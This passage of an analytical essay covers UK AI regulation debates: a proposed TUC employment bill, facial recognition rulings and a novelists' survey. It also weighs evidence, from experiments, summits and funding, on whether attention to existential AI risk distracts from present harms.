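The law firm CMS, in *Is the UK's "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation sustainable?*, warned of a "substantial (and human) administrative burden". It didn't estimate the cost, but the example suggests the concern is reasonable. The company needs an assessment, a consultation, a register and trained staff before it rejects any applicant, and then has to answer individual requests within weeks. CMS also asked whether the European Union's AI Act, by coming so early, might restrict AI before anyone knew its full effects. It didn't ask this about the TUC's bill, though an employer could.

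On the day the TUC published the bill, the centre stressed that employers could still use AI. It pointed to the audit defence, to "regulatory sandboxes" where companies could try new systems with some of the rules suspended, and to ministers' power to exempt businesses with fewer than ten employees from the assessments, explanations and reviews. The law would not take full effect for two years.

These concessions would ease some of the burden. The exemption would spare a corner shop, but not a company of 50. The audit defence would reduce an employer's risk of losing a discrimination claim but add to its work, because it would have to audit every stage of the system's development, including training data that perhaps only the supplier holds. The TUC argued that businesses needed the certainty of regulation, and the principle of regulating had some public support. In a YouGov poll that month,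 77% of working adults opposed using AI to make hiring decisions and 69% thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing such technology. The published questions did not cover what people would be willing to pay for such regulation.

### What became of the proposals

The employment bill had no government backing, and Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like* describes it as intended to generate debate. Other attempts had already stalled. Mick Whitley, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on AI and workers' rights in May 2023, and it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended that October. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, followed with a broader AI bill. He said in Computer Weekly's *TUC publishes legislative proposal to protect workers from AI* that people were already losing out to AI in recruitment, often without knowing it. The government said it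 would legislate when the time was right.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models. Its proposed law was not about employers. Neither that law, nor the general AI Bill that Glenster and Gilbert recommended, nor the TUC's draft appears to have passed by December 2026.

Parliament did change the rules on automated decisions. Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised Article 22 of Britain's data protection law. The new version gives organisations more freedom to make significant decisions without human involvement, provided that people can contest the result and obtain human intervention. The warehouse applicant would therefore have some of the protection that the TUC wanted, but only if the system had rejected her by itself. Article 22 would not have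 covered her if a recruiter had seriously considered her score before turning her down, although the employment bill still would have.

The government moved in the opposite direction from the centre on facial recognition. In December 2025 the Home Office said that it wanted police to use the technology at "significantly greater scale", and opened a consultation on a firmer legal framework, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Hours later it released tests by the National Physical Laboratory in which the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its search results. In January 2026 it announced 40 more live facial recognition units, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The next month Zoë Garbett, a Green politician then on the London Assembly, complained in *The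 unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) that there was still no primary legislation to govern it.

In April 2026, the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. The judges rejected the argument that it gave officers too much discretion over where and against whom to use the technology, and found that it respected the rights to privacy, expression and assembly (Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*). This weakens the centre's claim that the legal framework was inadequate, at least for London. But the court was judging a policy from September 2024, years after the trials that Radiya-Dixit examined. It also did not clear the software of bias, as the judges said they had heard only "thin submissions" on discrimination and no developed challenge. By opening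 the consultation, the government had already accepted the centre's point that the law needed strengthening, though it rejected the centre's remedy.

### Novelists, and a new home

In December 2024 the government began consulting on whether AI developers could train models on copyrighted work, and at first it favoured allowing this. For a study the centre published in November 2025, Clementine Collett, who had written the 2022 report on women's working lives with Neff, surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain, whose living depended on the outcome. About half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and more than a third said it had already reduced their income. The first figure is a forecast by people who had reason to fear AI, and the second relies on novelists' own judgement of why they earned less. The study continued Neff's earliest research, on who is harmed when a new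 industry grows.

On 20 July 2026 the centre joined the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, which works with companies on environmental and social problems. The Minderoo Foundation gave £3 million over three years to support the move. The institute said that the two would help businesses through "the AI transition", and that the money would pay for research to inform policy, strengthen democratic institutions and improve the governance of AI.

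Working with businesses through the institute fits the centre's earlier proposals, though it may seem odd for a centre whose director had called big technology businesses a threat to democracy in 2021. The generative AI brief had already urged companies to adopt the technology, and the employment bill dealt mainly with firms that use AI, which are the kind of business the institute can reach. Persuading them is also practical when Parliament has not passed the laws the centre wanted. The risk is that companies will follow only the advice they like, because a business network cannot give a rejected applicant the right to an answer.

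## Whether attention to existential risk draws attention from present harms

None of the centre's proposals depended on the distraction argument. People who do make it disagree about whether attention to existential risk takes public attention, a place on government agendas, or money away from present harms. Some add that talk of extinction suits AI companies. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

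### Who claims what

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that people and institutions can attend to only so much, and that people take cues from each other about what deserves notice, so a society tends to focus on a few subjects at a time.

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024) described a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the "abstract and mainly hypothetical issues" on the agendas of some of the most influential international initiatives. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee took the milder view that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but it would not rule out catastrophic risks.

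Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* said that talk of AI destroying humanity played into the technology companies' agenda.

Neff's 2023 remarks are mostly about the agenda, and only her phrase about science fiction is about public attention. The gaps she found at Bletchley are what one would expect if discussion of extinction had displaced other subjects, but she did not say that it had. She also feared that a few AI companies would become too powerful, though in the remarks reported that autumn she did not accuse them of promoting fears of extinction to gain that power.

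### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

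Each participant in the three main groups read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, depending on the group. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large the impact would be. If stories about extinction distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower. The table shows how much reading the stories changed those ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the stories had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

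| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
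| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is a decrease, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. The stories did work as warnings, since they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

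Participants in the third study rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, even though they had to suppose that each outcome had happened. This result is harder to interpret. Perhaps many of them did not take the scenarios literally.

Participants also saw only a few headlines in one survey, far less than months of news coverage. A larger limitation is that they did not have to choose between risks. They could rate bias and extinction nine out of ten each, but governments have limited time and staff. A summit lasts two days, and a regulator that hires a biosecurity specialist may have to do without an employment lawyer. An official could be equally worried about both risks and still put only one on the agenda, so the experiments cannot settle whether existential risk draws attention from present harms inside governments.

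In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about existential risk write, went too far in treating her result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, interprets the experiments better, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open whether agendas, funding and regulators are affected.

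People's behavior outside the laboratory looks similar. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023 than before it. Critics of those warnings, including Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster during the same period. ChatGPT had raised interest in almost everything to do with AI, so present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings, but these figures make a collapse in attention implausible.

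Warnings about extinction may not draw much public attention in the first place. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote that campaigns based on existential risk had failed to produce "sustained mobilization". They found that people became more concerned about AI when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Agendas from Bletchley to Delhi

The claim about agendas has more support, and Bletchley is the best example. *Big bang, low bar* notes in a reply to the *Nature* editorial that existential risk had come up at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament before the summit. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

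Yet in the same week President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as safety tests for powerful models. His administration had heard the same warnings as Sunak's government and chose a wider agenda. An international summit also has some reason to focus on dangers that cross borders.

The later summits allow a rough test. If attention to existential risk had been keeping work and accountability off the agenda, those subjects should have become more prominent once governments became less interested in existential risk.

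The Seoul summit in May 2024 mostly continued the work begun at Bletchley, but the agenda was already widening to include innovation and inclusion. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, says that companies presented frameworks for managing the risks of their models. The UK's AI Safety Institute announced grants for research on the risks of building AI into larger systems and infrastructure, according to techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit*.

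Neff discussed the results at the British Library that June, when the AI Fringe returned for half a day. She was concerned that the Bletchley summit had left out civil society and issues important to the Global South, and said the best thing to do when a technology enters an industry is to "speak to the people on the frontlines". She wanted better monitoring of AI systems and improvements to British law, and warned against giving a few American companies too much power. The Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024) reports these remarks and the centre's hope that the Paris summit would include more civil society groups. In this account, Neff does not mention existential risk, and her complaint is about who was included. Resham Kotecha of the Open Data Institute (2024), who sat on the same panel, also thought the Bletchley summit had included too few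 voices.

The French government renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. RUSI describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised", and says participants presented company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. A second RUSI article, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, adds that the programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised such frameworks in Seoul.

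"Excised" is a little strong. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, the official programme kept a track on trust in AI, which covered the network of national safety institutes and the international scientific report. But safety had clearly lost its central place, and some people were pleased, including MacCarthy (2025), who teaches at Georgetown University and called his article *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*.

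The Paris summit did discuss work. Christy Hoffman, the head of UNI Global Union, said there that AI could displace many millions of people within five years, and she asked for bargaining between employers and unions. She shared the stage with the chief executive of Airbus and the head of the International Labour Organization (UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit*). This was closer to what Neff had wanted in 2023. However, most of the attention that had moved away from safety went to investment and the adoption of AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, from a Washington think tank, identifies this as the main change from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. France's own economic aims complicate the comparison, but it suggests that present harms compete for attention with the promise of growth at least as much as with fears of extinction.

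Three days after the Paris AI summit, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wrote in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how criminals and hostile states might use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

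Sunak had promised that the institute would examine social harms such as bias as well as extreme risks, so a public body did drop a present harm from its work. Those who make the agenda claim could reasonably cite this. But ministers justified the change on grounds of national security and economic growth, and the announcement does not mention extinction. They also created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and one of its first subjects was AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which Neff had discussed on *Woman's Hour* during Bletchley. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, bias had never received much of the institute's attention. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected instead to the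 institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and warned that frontier models could themselves endanger national security.

The Delhi summit in February 2026 discussed extreme risks without leaving out present harms, although a place on the programme is not a government commitment. An Australian minister, Andrew Charlton, spoke about the role of workers (Charlton, *Speech to AI Summit*). In one session, speakers argued that AI safety had to go beyond technical questions (Digital Watch, *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact*). In another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for international coordination on safety because harms cross borders (Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026).

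The British Parliament covered a similar mix of topics within days. In a single session on 25 February, its Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned the AI minister and executives from Meta and Microsoft about misinformation, accountability, child safety and existential risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

Neff has focused mostly on present harms. She has spoken to the press about sexual deepfakes and about trusting chatbots' answers, and her centre has publicised the campaign behind the MP Jess Asato's legal action against Elon Musk's company xAI (Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy). Responsible AI UK, where she is deputy chief executive, published *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by Karanam, a researcher at University College London. Karanam reported on a survey of more than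 4,000 AI researchers and answered the title's question with "our survey suggests not".

### Money and corporate interest

Funding for work on present harms continued after the warnings of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI. In Britain, the government's £100 million for its frontier taskforce was about three times the £33 million that Professor Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London says was invested in Responsible AI UK.

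These sums do not show what funders would have done otherwise. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the 2023 awards may reflect older priorities. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that stories about AI risk shape funding by making some futures seem natural to plan for. That is plausible, and the £100 million may be an example, but proving a loss would require finding work on present harms that went unfunded as a result.

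The claim about companies is the hardest to test because it concerns motives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version into steps: talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, this attracts hype and investment, and the hype distracts from present harms. The paper's simpler explanation for the first steps is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and rapid development then made people worry about extinction. It also questions whether hype must distract from present harms, since companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. It accepts that executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could draw attention away from present harms, though they could do this without mentioning extinction.

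Companies have found the distraction argument useful too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out "proximate challenges". Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay on finite attention, is a vice president at Google. Their jobs do not make them wrong, but a critic who dismisses the extinction statement because executives signed it should apply the same standard to the distraction argument.

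Executives have continued to warn about AI while building it. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim told Fortune (2026), in an interview about extinction risk, that reducing the risks and making the most of the opportunity "go hand in hand". Extinction warnings can also be read as a reason to hold the companies that give them to account. That October, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *AI's existential crisis* that when companies warn of existential risks from their own products, the public that funds them should demand more than promises of growth.

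### The case for doing both

The most favourable Cambridge assessment of Bletchley came from outside Neff's centre. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, wrote the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*. He called the governments' agreement "much-needed progress". He argued that more data and computing power had kept producing more capable models, and that experts feared later ones might help people carry out large cyberattacks or design chemical weapons. He had helped to check whether six large AI companies followed the safety practices the government recommended, and none followed them all. He wanted regulators who could intervene at each stage of a model's development.

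Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that extreme risks "must not distract from existing challenges" such as bias and election misinformation. He regretted that most of the world had been absent, so he agreed with Neff about some of what was missing. He treated distraction as a mistake governments could avoid, which fits the evidence better than treating it as inevitable.

Attention to existential risk need not draw attention from present harms, partly because some remedies address both. A regulator with the power to inspect how a company trains and tests a model could look for discrimination as well as dangerous knowledge of chemistry. Liability gives a company a reason to test for any harm it might have to pay for. But other measures address only one kind of risk. Testing whether a model can help build weapons would not show a warehouse applicant why a system rejected her, and giving her a right to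 an explanation would not stop a cyberattack. Someone therefore still has to divide the budget between present harms and existential risk.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage from existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse, for example by weakening a society's ability to respond to them. If so, even people who care only about extinction have a reason to reduce present harms. The paper proposes mechanisms without estimating how likely they are, so governments cannot use it to decide how much to spend on present harms and how much on existential risk.

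### Capabilities and harms since Bletchley

The speed of progress is a reason to start work on severe risks early. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out in his assessment for the University of Cambridge that new models had unexpected abilities, some of which people discovered only months after release. A government that waits for a dangerous ability to appear may therefore have little time to prepare.

By 2025 ministers had made cyberattacks, one of the dangers he mentioned, part of the AI Security Institute's remit. A large attack could be catastrophic without threatening human survival, so a government can prepare for one without settling the argument about extinction.

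Present harms have reached the courts. In 2025 several families sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a relative's suicide. The company introduced parental controls the same year.

These are allegations, but they support Neff's emphasis on accountability. Lawsuits begin after the damage is done, and clearer duties might prevent some of it. The suits cannot show whether governments would have imposed such duties sooner if they had talked less about frontier risks.
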